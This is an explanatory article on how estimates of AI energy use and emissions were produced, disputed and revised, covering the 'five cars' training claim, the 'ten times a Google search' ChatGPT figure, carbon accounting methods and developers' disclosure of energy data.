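# How estimates of AI energy use were produced, disputed and revised, and what they teach about AI impact metrics

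## What does a figure for AI energy use measure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT run on specialised chips, which companies keep by the thousand in data centres. The chips draw electricity, the equipment that cools them draws more, and generating that electricity usually emits greenhouse gases and uses water. Since 2019 researchers, journalists, companies and governments have tried to estimate these amounts, and a few of their estimates became famous: training one AI model emits as much carbon as five cars, a chatbot query uses ten times the energy of a web search, and an email written by a chatbot uses a bottle of water. Researchers have since disputed or revised each of them.

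*Understanding AI Energy Use*, by the energy researchers Koomey and Masanet, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and that AI servers used about 15% of that. Estimates for a single request are much less certain. Public estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a 2025 study by the Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from decisions about what to count and guesses about machines that only their owners can inspect.

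### Watt-hours, training and tokens

A watt is a rate of energy use. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so a 10-watt bulb uses 10 Wh every hour. A thousand watt-hours is a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills. The average American household uses about 29,000 Wh a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. Figures for training a model are usually in megawatt-hours (MWh, a million Wh), and figures for countries in terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion Wh).

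Training builds a model by having computers work through a huge body of text and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does its task well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training happens occasionally and uses a great deal of energy each time. Inference uses little energy per request but runs continuously, and Koomey and Masanet think it may become the larger share of energy use. A training figure is therefore a one-off total, while inference figures are usually given per request. Training figures also depend on what they count as training. Ostrovsky points out that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned versions as on the final run, so a figure for the final run alone leaves out most of the computing behind a model.

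Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) gives "un-", "break" and "able" as examples. For OpenAI's models, a token averages about three quarters of a word. A model reads a whole question in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, and writing usually takes most of the energy. In tests on a single Nvidia A100 chip, *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that energy use rose in an almost exactly straight line with the number of tokens written, while lengthening the question made hardly any difference up to about 2,000 tokens.

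### From calculations to carbon

Anyone without a meter on the machine has to work out a request's energy in steps. Count the calculations that the request needs. Divide by the speed at which the chip really works, which gives chip time. Multiply by the power that the chip and its server draw, scale the result up to the whole building, and convert to grams of carbon. In one line:

$$G = \frac{N \times c}{S \times u} \times \frac{P}{3600} \times \mathrm{PUE} \times \frac{I}{1000}$$

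$N$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $c$ is the number of calculations per token. $S$ is the chip's maximum speed in calculations per second, and $u$ is its utilisation, the share of that maximum a real workload achieves. The first fraction is therefore chip time in seconds. $P$ is the power per chip in watts, and dividing by 3,600 converts watt-seconds to watt-hours. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. $I$ is the carbon intensity of the electricity, in grams of greenhouse gas per kilowatt-hour, and $G$ is the emissions in grams. Without the last factor, the formula gives energy in watt-hours.

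Utilisation is the hardest of these for an outsider to estimate. Chips that answer requests spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so operators process requests in batches to keep them busy. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* puts utilisation at 10%, based partly on prices. A rented chip running at full capacity could have produced a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download and host, for about 22 cents, while hosting companies charged $3.50 on average. Some of that gap may be profit or other costs, so the 10% is a rough inference.

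A power figure also depends on which equipment it covers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is rated at 700 watts, but a server with eight of them can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also needs ordinary processors, memory and other parts. The building uses more power still. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling, fans and power losses take another 0.2 kWh for every kilowatt-hour of computing. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the industry average at 1.52, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight.

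A hypothetical request, with round numbers close to those Epoch AI used, produces a 500-token answer. Each token takes 200 billion calculations, so the request needs 100 trillion. The chip can do 1,000 trillion a second but achieves a tenth of that, so the request takes one second. The chip draws 500 watts and its share of the server draws another 400, so the request uses 900 watt-seconds, or 0.25 Wh. A PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 0.30 Wh. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the request causes 0.12 grams of emissions.

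Water use is calculated one step earlier, from computing electricity. The usual measure, water usage effectiveness, is litres of water per kilowatt-hour of that electricity. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.15 litres for Google's data centres, and at that rate the invented request would use about 0.3 millilitres. This is water consumed, which is mostly lost to evaporation. Water withdrawn is a larger quantity because it includes water that a data centre later returns. Neither covers the water that power stations use.

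### One assumption at a time

| Change to the invented request | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 Wh | 0.12 g |
| Answer of 5,000 tokens instead of 500 | 3.0 Wh | 1.2 g |
| Utilisation of 5% instead of 10% | 0.60 Wh | 0.24 g |
| Count the chip only, without server or building | 0.14 Wh | 0.06 g |
| Grid at 50 g per kWh instead of 400 | 0.30 Wh | 0.015 g |

The answer-length row probably understates the energy used by long answers, because the formula holds everything else constant. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 models and found that problem-solving, where a model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, produced about 10 times as many tokens as ordinary conversation and used about 25 times the energy per response. Long answers fill up the chip's memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch and each token takes more energy.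 Oviedo and colleagues estimated only a 13-fold rise for answers about 15 times longer, but they held the chip's speed constant for very long answers and acknowledge that this probably understates the energy. Very long inputs also raise energy use. Epoch AI estimated around 2.5 Wh for a request with 10,000 tokens of input and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000.

Utilisation affects the result just as directly. The doubling in the table is an upper limit, because a half-idle chip draws somewhat less power, but the effect in practice is still large. Chung and colleagues found that bigger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five with the same model and hardware. Small laboratory tests that run one request at a time therefore tend to give high figures.

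The system boundary is the list of what an estimate counts. Elsworth and colleagues at Google put the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant at 0.24 Wh. The AI chips account for 0.14 Wh of that, the processors and memory beside them for 0.06, and idle standby machines and building overhead for 0.02 each. Counting only the chips would therefore lower the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh. The researchers also give a figure of 0.10 Wh, which is lower still because it counts only the chips in the most efficient tenth of the company's data centres.

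Even the wide version leaves out training, the user's device and the internet connection. Including a share of the energy spent on developing the model raises the figure further, as in Ostrovsky's estimate of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. An estimate can also include embodied emissions, which come from making the chips, servers and buildings. For BLOOM, an open research model from 2022, the hardware's embodied emissions were a little under half of those from the training electricity. BLOOM trained on low-carbon French power, so the hardware's share would have been much smaller on a dirtier grid.

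Training one model can use more electricity than training another but cause lower emissions, because some grids emit less carbon per unit of electricity. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) lists 520 MWh and 30 tonnes of emissions for training BLOOM, and 157 MWh and 101 tonnes for OLMo 2 13B, another open model.

### Two ways to count purchased electricity

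Carbon intensity also depends on how companies' contracts for clean power are counted. The GHG Protocol, whose rules most corporate emissions reports follow, requires two totals. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where a company operates, while the market-based method follows the company's own electricity purchases. A firm that buys enough wind power over a year can thus report low market-based emissions even if its data centres ran on gas-fired electricity on many nights.

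Location-based and market-based figures can differ widely. For 2025, Google's parent company Alphabet reported emissions from purchased energy of 15.1 million tonnes by location and 2.8 million by market, in a schedule attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. Its energy contracts reduce the North American total by more than nine tenths but the total for Asia and the Pacific by only about a sixth. These totals cover the whole company, and AI accounts for only part of them. Google's 2024 emissions intensity was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by location and 94 by market, which would give the invented request either 0.10 or 0.03 grams. Critics have objected to Google's use of the market-based intensity in its per-prompt figure.

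The GHG Protocol has proposed that large companies match their clean-power contracts to their consumption hour by hour. The proposal received little support in consultation, especially from companies, and in July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several alternatives.

### Measurements, estimates, scenarios and statements

A measurement comes from an instrument. Chung and colleagues recorded the energy used by real chips in 1,858 configurations, and anyone with the same equipment can repeat the work. But a measurement applies only to the set-up tested. Two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, gave results that differed by a factor of six. One of them, AI Energy Score, ran requests one at a time, whereas a commercial service would process them in batches.

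Outsiders without access to the machines have to estimate their energy use. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) sets out one method, because direct measurement often requires power instruments or access to the operator's hardware. Oviedo's team simplified the formula by using published benchmarks of how many tokens per second a server produces, which removes the need to guess calculations and utilisation separately. Garland and Heneghan label their inputs as measured or assumed, and many are assumed, including a 31% allowance for uneven demand, networking and spare machines that they adopted from Oviedo's team. Both teams and Epoch AI also assume that a busy server draws around 70% of its maximum power. Because the three estimates share some assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

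A scenario is a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions, which need not be the most likely ones. Oviedo's team estimated that a billion ordinary queries a day would use about 0.7 gigawatt-hours (0.7 billion Wh), or 1.7 gigawatt-hours if a tenth of the queries were long reasoning ones. Koomey and Masanet recommend sets of scenarios over single projections for AI because demand, efficiency and policy could each develop in several ways. Quoting one scenario from such a set as a forecast can mislead readers.

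Company statements vary most in quality. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, without saying what the figure included or how it was calculated. Google published a detailed method based on measurements of its own fleet, but notes in a footnote to *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* that its per-prompt estimates "have not been independently verified". Ernst & Young reviewed Alphabet's annual totals, but only to a standard of limited assurance, which is well short of a full examination.

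### Why outsiders had to estimate

Developers know most of the quantities in the formula, including how large their models are, how long the answers run, which chips they use and how heavily. For most commercial models, they have published little or none of this. Epoch AI suggests that trade secrets are a likely reason. It adds that the resulting confusion, which often leads people to overestimate AI's energy use, does not help the companies either.

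Luccioni and colleagues tracked what developers disclosed about the energy use and emissions of their AI models. They took 754 notable models released from 2010 to early 2025 from Epoch AI's database and sorted them by type of disclosure. Disclosure was direct if the developer reported energy or emissions, whether metered or estimated, and indirect if the developer published enough for others to make an estimate, such as the amount of computing used in training or the model itself. Up to 2018, when models were small and few people asked about their energy use, no developer disclosed directly and only 17% of models came with indirect information. Direct disclosure then rose to a peak of 10% of the models released in 2022, and fell sharply as commercial products took over. By the first quarter of 2025, most new notable models had neither kind of disclosure.

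Counting models gives an obscure research system the same weight as a popular product, so the same team also looked at use. OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models, publishes its traffic. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens went through models with no disclosure, 14% through those with indirect disclosure and 2% through those with direct disclosure. Only one of the 20 most-used models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had direct figures. These percentages describe only OpenRouter, which leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini in the companies' own apps. Both counts predate Google's paper, published that August.

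## Did training one AI model emit as much carbon as five cars?

The first estimate by outsiders to become famous appeared in June 2019 in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing), by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum. It put the emissions of one Google research project at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2-equivalent, a unit that expresses greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. An average American car causes about 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including manufacture and fuel, so the project's estimated emissions were about equal to those of five cars.

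The five-car estimate was for an automated search through thousands of possible model designs, a much bigger job than training one model. Google later showed that the estimate was about 88 times too high even for the search. By then journalists had reported it as the emissions from training "an AI model", and people still quote it that way, although training some newer models has emitted far more than five cars. The claim therefore has three separate faults: it relies on a wrong input, treats a special case as typical, and treats an old figure as current.

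### The 2019 calculation

Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst wanted language researchers to notice how much energy their experiments used. They trained several well-known models on their own graphics chips for up to a day each and recorded the power draw. They took the full training times from the papers that introduced the models. To estimate emissions, they assumed a PUE of 1.58, the average for data centres in 2018, and the US average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

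Ordinary training runs had low emissions. Training the smaller version of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100 chips. It used 27 kWh, about a day's electricity for an American household, and emitted 26 pounds. The larger version emitted 192 pounds. The highest emissions figure for a single run was 1,438 pounds, for Google's language model BERT, which is less than one passenger's share of a return flight between New York and San Francisco.

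The 626,155-pound estimate was for a different kind of job, neural architecture search, in which a computer generates many variants of a design, trains each for a while and keeps the best. Researchers at Google had tried 15,000 variants of the Transformer this way and called the best one the Evolved Transformer. Strubell's team had no record of the electricity the search used, so they based their estimate on its total length, which Google's researchers had published as 979 million training steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to a model's parameters.

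1. The larger Transformer needs 84 hours for 300,000 steps on a machine with eight P100s. At that speed, 979 million steps take 274,120 hours, or about 31 years on one machine.
2. The machine draws 1,515 watts, which gives about 415,000 kWh.
3. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.58 gives 656,347 kWh.
4. At 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour, emissions are 626,155 pounds.

The paper also gave a better-documented example of emissions from model development. The team went through the logs of one of their earlier projects, a language model that took six months and 4,789 training jobs to develop. Training the finished model once emitted 39 pounds. The whole project emitted 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much but still less than two thirds of one car's lifetime emissions.

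### Where the factor of 88 comes from

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues corrected the estimate in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Most of them worked at Google, and they included all the researchers who had run the search, so they could look up what had happened. Their figures allow the estimate to be rebuilt in two stages.

| | 2019 estimate | Corrected for model size | As Google ran it |
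|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | P100 | P100 | TPU v2 |
| Chip-hours | 2,190,000 | 120,000 | 33,000 |
| Watts per chip, with its share of the server | 189 | 189 | 208 |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Electricity | 656 MWh | 35 MWh | 7.5 MWh |
| Emissions | 284 t | 15.2 t | 3.2 t |
| Car lifetimes | 5.0 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

Strubell and colleagues' larger mistake was assuming that every step of the search trained a full-size Transformer. To save time and money, Google's researchers had tested the variants on a small stand-in, called a proxy task, and scaled up only the best ones. The small model needed 2.3 times less computing per step, and each step processed an eighth as much text. Together, these differences made the estimate 18.7 times too high, regardless of which chips and electricity one assumes.

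The remaining factor of about five comes from the equipment. Google ran the search on its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which used 3.3 times less energy than P100s for this work. Its data centre in Georgia had a PUE of 1.10, which accounts for another factor of 1.4.

The electricity supply explains almost none of the gap between Strubell's estimate and 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour is 0.433 kilograms (Patterson's team print it as 0.423), and the Georgia site's electricity caused 0.431 kilograms per kilowatt-hour in the month of the search. Google is well known for buying renewable energy, and an early challenge, CleanTechnica's *No, Machine Learning Does Not Have A Huge Carbon Debt* (2019), assumed that the search had run on it. This cut the estimate to about 10 tonnes, much closer to 3.2 tonnes, but for the wrong reason, because the article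 accepted the figure of 656 MWh of electricity, which most needed correction.

The 2019 estimate probably assumed too little power per chip. Google's engineers measured P100s training the larger Transformer and found that each chip and its share of the supporting equipment drew 296 watts, while Strubell's team had assumed 189. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differed. Using the higher value would raise the corrected estimate for P100s from about 15 tonnes to about 24.

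### What outsiders could have known

Google had not said which data centre ran the search or how much power a TPU draws. It published the PUE of its sites every quarter, but that is of limited use to someone who does not know which site ran the search. The facts about the small stand-in model were public but hard to piece together, and Patterson and colleagues agree that the search paper scattered them over several subsections.

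Beside the P100 estimate, the 2019 paper's table has a row for the same search on TPUs, with a running time of 32,623 hours. That almost exactly matches the 200 chips Google used for 6.8 days, or about 32,640 chip-hours. The TPU estimate avoided the mistake about model size because the search paper gave the small model's speed on TPUs directly. But Strubell and colleagues left the emissions for that row blank because they could find no public figure for the chip's power. With the 208 watts that Google later disclosed, and the same average PUE and grid as before, the row would have shown about 4.6 tonnes, less than a tenth of a car's lifetime emissions.

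The two rows were also inconsistent. They implied that one TPU did the work of 67 P100s, whereas Google later put the real ratio for this search at 3.6. Readers could have spotted the problem in 2019 by dividing one row by the other.

Strubell replied to Google's criticism in a Twitter thread. She called Google's figures "technically more correct" than hers, but said this was mainly because Google had used proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of its data centres. She said her team's estimates had been reasonable given the information available in 2019, when she was a graduate student. She also objected that Jeff Dean and David Patterson, much more senior researchers at Google, kept returning to an old estimate when far larger models were coming into use. In a podcast interview with Bender and Hanna (2023), *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*,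 she added that the paper had stated which hardware and grid it assumed. She accepted that the estimate was wrong for that one search.

Her defence works well for the factor of five, because Google's better equipment does not invalidate an estimate for P100s in an average American data centre. It works less well for the factor of 18.7, because that error concerned details Google had published, and nobody running the same search on P100s would have emitted 284 tonnes. Carbon intensity, her example of information only Google had, turned out not to matter.

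Both sides, however, concluded that researchers should report energy use. If Google had published the search's electricity use, nobody would have needed to estimate it. The 2021 paper's first recommendation is that researchers measure and report the energy used by large projects, because others cannot easily reconstruct it later.

### From a table to a headline

Even a perfect estimate of the search's emissions would have been a poor guide to the emissions from training one model. Luccioni and colleagues, including Strubell, trace the confusion to a widely shared tweet by a co-author of the 2019 paper, which showed a table containing the five-car comparison. They point out that the paper was written for specialists, who would have understood what the number covered. But the paper's layout made the number easy to misread. Its comparison with cars and flights lists the 626,155 pounds under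 the heading "Training one model (GPU)", and only the words "w/ neural architecture search" show that the number covers the search.

Karen Hao, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, had been waiting for a paper that quantified AI's energy use. In *Karen Hao on how to train your AI*, she told Hickey that she heard about this one over lunch with a friend, who had seen a tweet about it two days earlier. The paper was not yet online, so she pressed Strubell for a copy.

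Hao's article in MIT Technology Review (2019), published on 6 June, had a headline claiming that training "a single AI model" could emit as much carbon as five cars. The opening linked the 626,000 pounds to "training several common large AI models". Well below the headline, Hao correctly explained that the high figure came from neural architecture search and that BERT, the highest-emitting model without it, had caused roughly 1,400 pounds. She later criticised her article on a different point, saying she should have distinguished more clearly between research models and the smaller ones that businesses use every day.

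Later versions dropped the remaining qualifications. Within ten days, New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet* (2019) gave the footprint of "training a single AI" as up to 284 tonnes. In December 2020, The Conversation's *It takes a lot of energy for machines to learn* said that, by some estimates, training "an AI model" emits as much as building and driving five cars. The claim no longer included "can", "up to" or the search. It was still circulating in 2025, when Luccioni's team found it in 9 of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use.

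Researchers made the same mistake. Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, complained that some papers had treated the estimate for the search as the estimate for training the model it found. Those papers reported that training the Evolved Transformer took two million chip-hours and emitted as much carbon as five cars. Patterson estimated that training actually took 120 TPU-hours, cost $40 and produced 2.4 kilograms of emissions, which would mean the search emitted about 1,300 times as much carbon as one training run.

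The 2.4-kilogram figure accounts for the clean power Google bought for its Iowa data centre. Using the local grid's average carbon intensity instead, the 2021 paper gives 14.3 kilograms for the same run. On that basis, the search still emitted about 225 times as much as one training run.

Strubell and colleagues included the search partly as an example of spending a great deal for little gain, since it had improved a standard score for translation quality by only 0.1. Patterson and colleagues replied that a search happens once and many people can reuse the result. The Evolved Transformer reached the same accuracy as the ordinary one with about 25% less energy. Patterson's team estimates that Google's use of it for a chatbot called Meena alone saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted. That saving is real only if Google would otherwise have trained Meena with the older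 design. Even without that saving, counting the whole search against each model that uses its result would count the same emissions many times.

### Later models passed five cars

The 2021 paper that cut the estimate for the search to 3.2 tonnes also estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the discredited figure. Its acknowledgements credit Strubell with suggesting that the team add data on large recent models. OpenAI supplied the measurements, and the team calculated the emissions using the average carbon intensity of American electricity.

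Luccioni and colleagues collected figures for newer models, most of which the developers had reported themselves. Training Google's Gemma family emitted about 1,248 tonnes, and Meta's Llama 3 family 11,390 tonnes. The last column below divides the emissions by the 126,000 pounds per car used in the 2019 paper.

| Model or family | Developer | Emissions from training (tonnes) | Car lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
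| BLOOM | BigScience | 30 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Ai2 | 101 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 552 | 10 |
| Gemma family | Google | 1,248 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 1,354 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 8,930 | 156 |
| Llama 3 family | Meta | 11,390 | 199 |

Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, is the most recent of these. Training it used 3,500 MWh, nearly three times as much as GPT-3, but emitted far less than training the largest Llama model of the year before. Emissions have not risen with every release, because developers build models of many sizes and train them on different grids. Figures for model families add up several models, so they are not comparable with a figure for a single model.

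Training large AI models now emits more than the 2019 headline figure, because companies train on a scale that nobody had attempted then. The figure was still wrong in 2019. It was 88 times too high for the search it described, and thousands of times too high for the ordinary training runs that readers thought it described. Large models are also not typical. As Luccioni's team note, developers train them rarely, much as Google ran its search once, and most training runs emit very little. Training OLMo 20M, a very small research model in their list, emitted 0.3 tonnes.

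Comparisons with cars can also confuse readers because they do not always use the same unit. Scientific American described GPT-3's 552 tonnes as equal to 123 petrol cars driven for a year. The 2019 comparison used a car's lifetime emissions, including manufacture, and by that measure 552 tonnes is about ten cars. Going from "five cars" in 2019 to "123 cars" for GPT-3 therefore looks like a 25-fold rise in emissions, when the underlying figures differ by a factor of two.

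Patterson and other Google researchers argued in 2022 that developers could cut the energy of training by up to 100 times, and its emissions by up to 1,000 times, through more efficient model designs, specialised chips, cloud data centres and cleaner locations. They predicted that the worldwide footprint of training would shrink if these practices became standard. Strubell told Bender and Hanna that the argument ignored Jevons's paradox, the tendency for people to use more of something when efficiency makes it cheaper. The reported figures so far are consistent with her view, since training Llama 3.1 405B emitted 16 times as much carbon as training GPT-3. But figures for single models cannot settle the question, because the prediction was about the total for all training worldwide.

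Google's own data show that a few large models can account for a tiny share of the energy a company uses for training. In 2021 Patterson's team calculated that training four of Google's large language models had used less than 0.005% of the company's annual electricity, and concluded that such training was insignificant. A year later Patterson reported that machine learning accounted for 10% to 15% of Google's energy use, and that two fifths of this went to training. All training therefore used 4% to 6% of Google's energy, roughly a thousand times as much as those four models.

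## Where did the claim that ChatGPT uses ten times the energy of a Google search come from?

Patterson reported that inference took the other three fifths of the energy Google spent on machine learning. Public attention moved to inference after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the claim that a ChatGPT query uses about 3 Wh of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search, had become famous.

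Nobody outside OpenAI had measured ChatGPT's electricity use, so Alex de Vries, a PhD candidate at VU Amsterdam, estimated it in two ways in an October 2023 article in the energy journal *Joule*. He multiplied an old figure for the energy of a Google search by a ratio from a remark about the cost of chatbots, which gave 3 Wh per request. He also took an estimate of how many servers ChatGPT needed, assumed they ran at full power all day, and divided by the number of requests, which gave 2.9 Wh. In February 2025 Epoch AI redid the calculation for a newer model and got 0.3 Wh. The largest part of the difference comes from the assumed length of ChatGPT's answers.

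### A remark about cost

In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a standard keyword search. He was talking about money, in an article about Google's profits that Inquirer Business (2023) also ran as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem*. He expected the expense to fall soon, calling it "a couple year problem at worst".

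De Vries converted a cost ratio into an electricity estimate in two sentences, which appear in *From myth to metrics*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. He cited Hennessy's ratio, added that a standard Google search reportedly used 0.3 Wh, and inferred about 3 Wh per interaction. That inference holds only if electricity makes up the same share of the cost of a chatbot's answer as it does of a search.

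A ratio of costs is weak evidence for a ratio of electricity use, because most of the cost of an AI answer is the chips. *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put ChatGPT's computing costs at $694,444 a day. De Vries calculated that the same servers used 564 MWh a day. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $56,000, or 8% of the total. Nobody had published the equivalent share for search, which would be needed to convert the ratio of costs into a ratio of electricity.

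Even the cost ratio was uncertain. The Reuters article included a Morgan Stanley estimate that a Google search cost about a fifth of a cent, and a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that a ChatGPT conversation cost a couple of cents or more. Those figures give a ratio of ten or higher, but a conversation usually contains several answers. Patel and Ahmad put the cost of one answer at 0.36 cents, less than twice Morgan Stanley's figure for a search. Their own figure for a search was 1.06 cents, because they spread all of the search business's running costs over its queries, and this made a ChatGPT answer cheaper than a search. These estimates cover different costs, and Hennessy did not explain what his covered. Luccioni and colleagues also point out that he had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied its computing, so his information was second-hand.

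### An old figure for search

The Google search figure used in the comparison was 14 years old. Google (2009) published it in a blog post that January to rebut a claim that a typical search used half the energy of boiling a kettle and emitted 7 grams of carbon dioxide. Google put the figures at 0.0003 kWh (0.3 Wh) and 0.2 grams. It said that each server involved in an average query worked on it for a few thousandths of a second, and that the total included work done beforehand, such as building the search index.

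The two estimates for the same search differed by a factor of 35 and used different system boundaries. Alex Wissner-Gross, the physicist behind the 7-gram estimate, seems to have divided all of Google's emissions by the number of searches, which would count emissions from machines kept in reserve. Willison (2009), a software developer, wrote that Google had counted only the servers processing the query.

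De Vries's estimate of 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request covers every server ChatGPT was thought to need, including the hours when they sat idle, while the 0.3 Wh figure for a Google search leaves out idle machines. Dividing one by the other makes ChatGPT look worse than a like-for-like comparison would.

The search figure dates from 2009, so the current ratio could be higher or lower than ten. Chips and data centres have become far more efficient since then, which would lower the energy per search. But Google now uses language models to interpret queries and rank pages, and it places AI-written summaries above many results, which could raise it. Epoch AI listed both effects but did not try to estimate the energy of a modern search.

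### A count of servers

Patel and Ahmad wanted to know how chatbots would affect search engines' profits, so they estimated how many servers ChatGPT needed and how much it cost to run. They assumed that it had 13 million daily users, who each received 15 responses a day averaging 2,000 tokens, and that the model had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. They concluded that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips. They invited readers to challenge the assumptions but believed the result was roughly right.

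According to Epoch AI, it was de Vries who turned this into electricity, by multiplying the servers by their maximum power. IT World Canada reported his total of 564 MWh a day. The whole calculation fits on one line:

$$\frac{3{,}617 \text{ servers} \times 6.5 \text{ kW} \times 24 \text{ h}}{13 \text{ million users} \times 15 \text{ responses}} = \frac{564 \text{ MWh}}{195 \text{ million}} = 2.9 \text{ Wh}$$

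The 6.5 kilowatts comes from dividing 564 MWh per day among 3,617 servers, which gives each server 156 kWh per day, or a constant 6.5 kilowatts. Epoch AI gives the A100 server's maximum as 800 watts per chip, or 6.4 kilowatts for eight chips, which is the same to within rounding. So the calculation assumes that every server runs at maximum power all the time.

That conflicts with Patel and Ahmad's own assumptions. They assumed the hardware was idle half the time, which is one reason their server count was so high, and an idle server does not draw its maximum power. At 70% of maximum, the share Epoch AI later used, the result would fall to 2.0 Wh. But the 6.5 kilowatts covers only the server, not the building's cooling and power losses, and adding 20% for those brings the result back up to 2.4 Wh. Power draw was therefore a modest source of error.

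The assumed answer length was a much bigger problem. Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 words. At fifteen such answers a day, each of 13 million people would have received 22,500 words, which takes an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. Some users may have read that much, but it is an implausible average.

Four days after their first article, Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Peeling The Onion’s Layers*, reported that 84 real answers from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot averaged about 350 tokens, including any that users did not see. They used this lower number, along with Google's cheaper chips and an assumption that a fifth of searches need no AI, to lower their estimate of the yearly cost of adding a chatbot to Google search from $36 billion to $3 billion. Bing's answers may well have been shorter than ChatGPT's. But if energy rises in proportion to answer length, using 350 tokens instead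 of 2,000 would have lowered the estimate from 2.9 Wh to 0.5 Wh.

### Why two matching guesses were weak evidence

De Vries published both calculations, but the closeness of their results, 3 Wh and 2.9 Wh, is weak evidence that either is right. Two matching measurements would support each other, but these figures were calculated from guesses, and changing a single guess breaks the agreement. If a Google search in 2023 used half as much energy as in 2009, the calculation from Hennessy's remark gives 1.5 Wh. If ChatGPT's answers averaged 500 tokens, the calculation from servers gives 0.7 Wh.

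In February 2023, Morgan Stanley projected that Google would pay an extra $6 billion if a chatbot handled half of its 3.3 trillion yearly searches with 50-word answers. That is 0.36 cents per answer. Patel and Ahmad got the same figure for ChatGPT that month, but the match means little because they assumed answers 30 times as long.

There was also one actual measurement of a similar model. Luccioni and other researchers had metered BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, at roughly 4 Wh per request. Epoch AI explains why this figure is of little use for estimating ChatGPT's energy use. BLOOM was running as a research service in 2022, handling 558 requests an hour without batching them, and its chips drew only about a quarter of their rated power. Oviedo and colleagues later also argued that public estimates often overlook how efficiently large systems run.

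### From one article to the IEA, EPRI and Goldman Sachs

De Vries had hedged the figure with "reportedly" and "suggesting". In January 2024 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, used the figure in its *Electricity 2024* report. According to S&P Global, the IEA put a typical Google search at 0.3 Wh and a ChatGPT request at 2.9 Wh. The IEA added that with 9 billion searches a day the difference would come to "almost 10 TWh of additional electricity in a year".

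The IEA's total is slightly too high even on its own inputs. Nine billion requests a day at 2.9 Wh each use 9.5 TWh a year. If chatbot answers replaced ordinary searches, each request would add only 2.6 Wh, or 8.5 TWh a year in total. The larger total is right only if Google ran the chatbot on top of every ordinary search. Two years later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated that doing all conventional searches as simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh.

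In May 2024 the figure reached the American power industry through *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit whose research utilities use for planning. Its opening summary puts a ChatGPT request at 2.9 Wh and concludes that "AI queries" need ten times the electricity of traditional Google queries, extending an estimate for one product to AI in general.

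A chart in the same white paper puts the electricity used per request at 0.3 Wh for an ordinary Google search, 2.9 Wh for ChatGPT and 3.96 Wh for BLOOM, and gives two estimates for an AI-powered Google search, 6.9 and 8.9 Wh. The 8.9 Wh figure, which EPRI credits to SemiAnalysis, reuses the ChatGPT estimate, though readers of the chart would naturally conclude that AI search needs two or three times as much electricity as ChatGPT.

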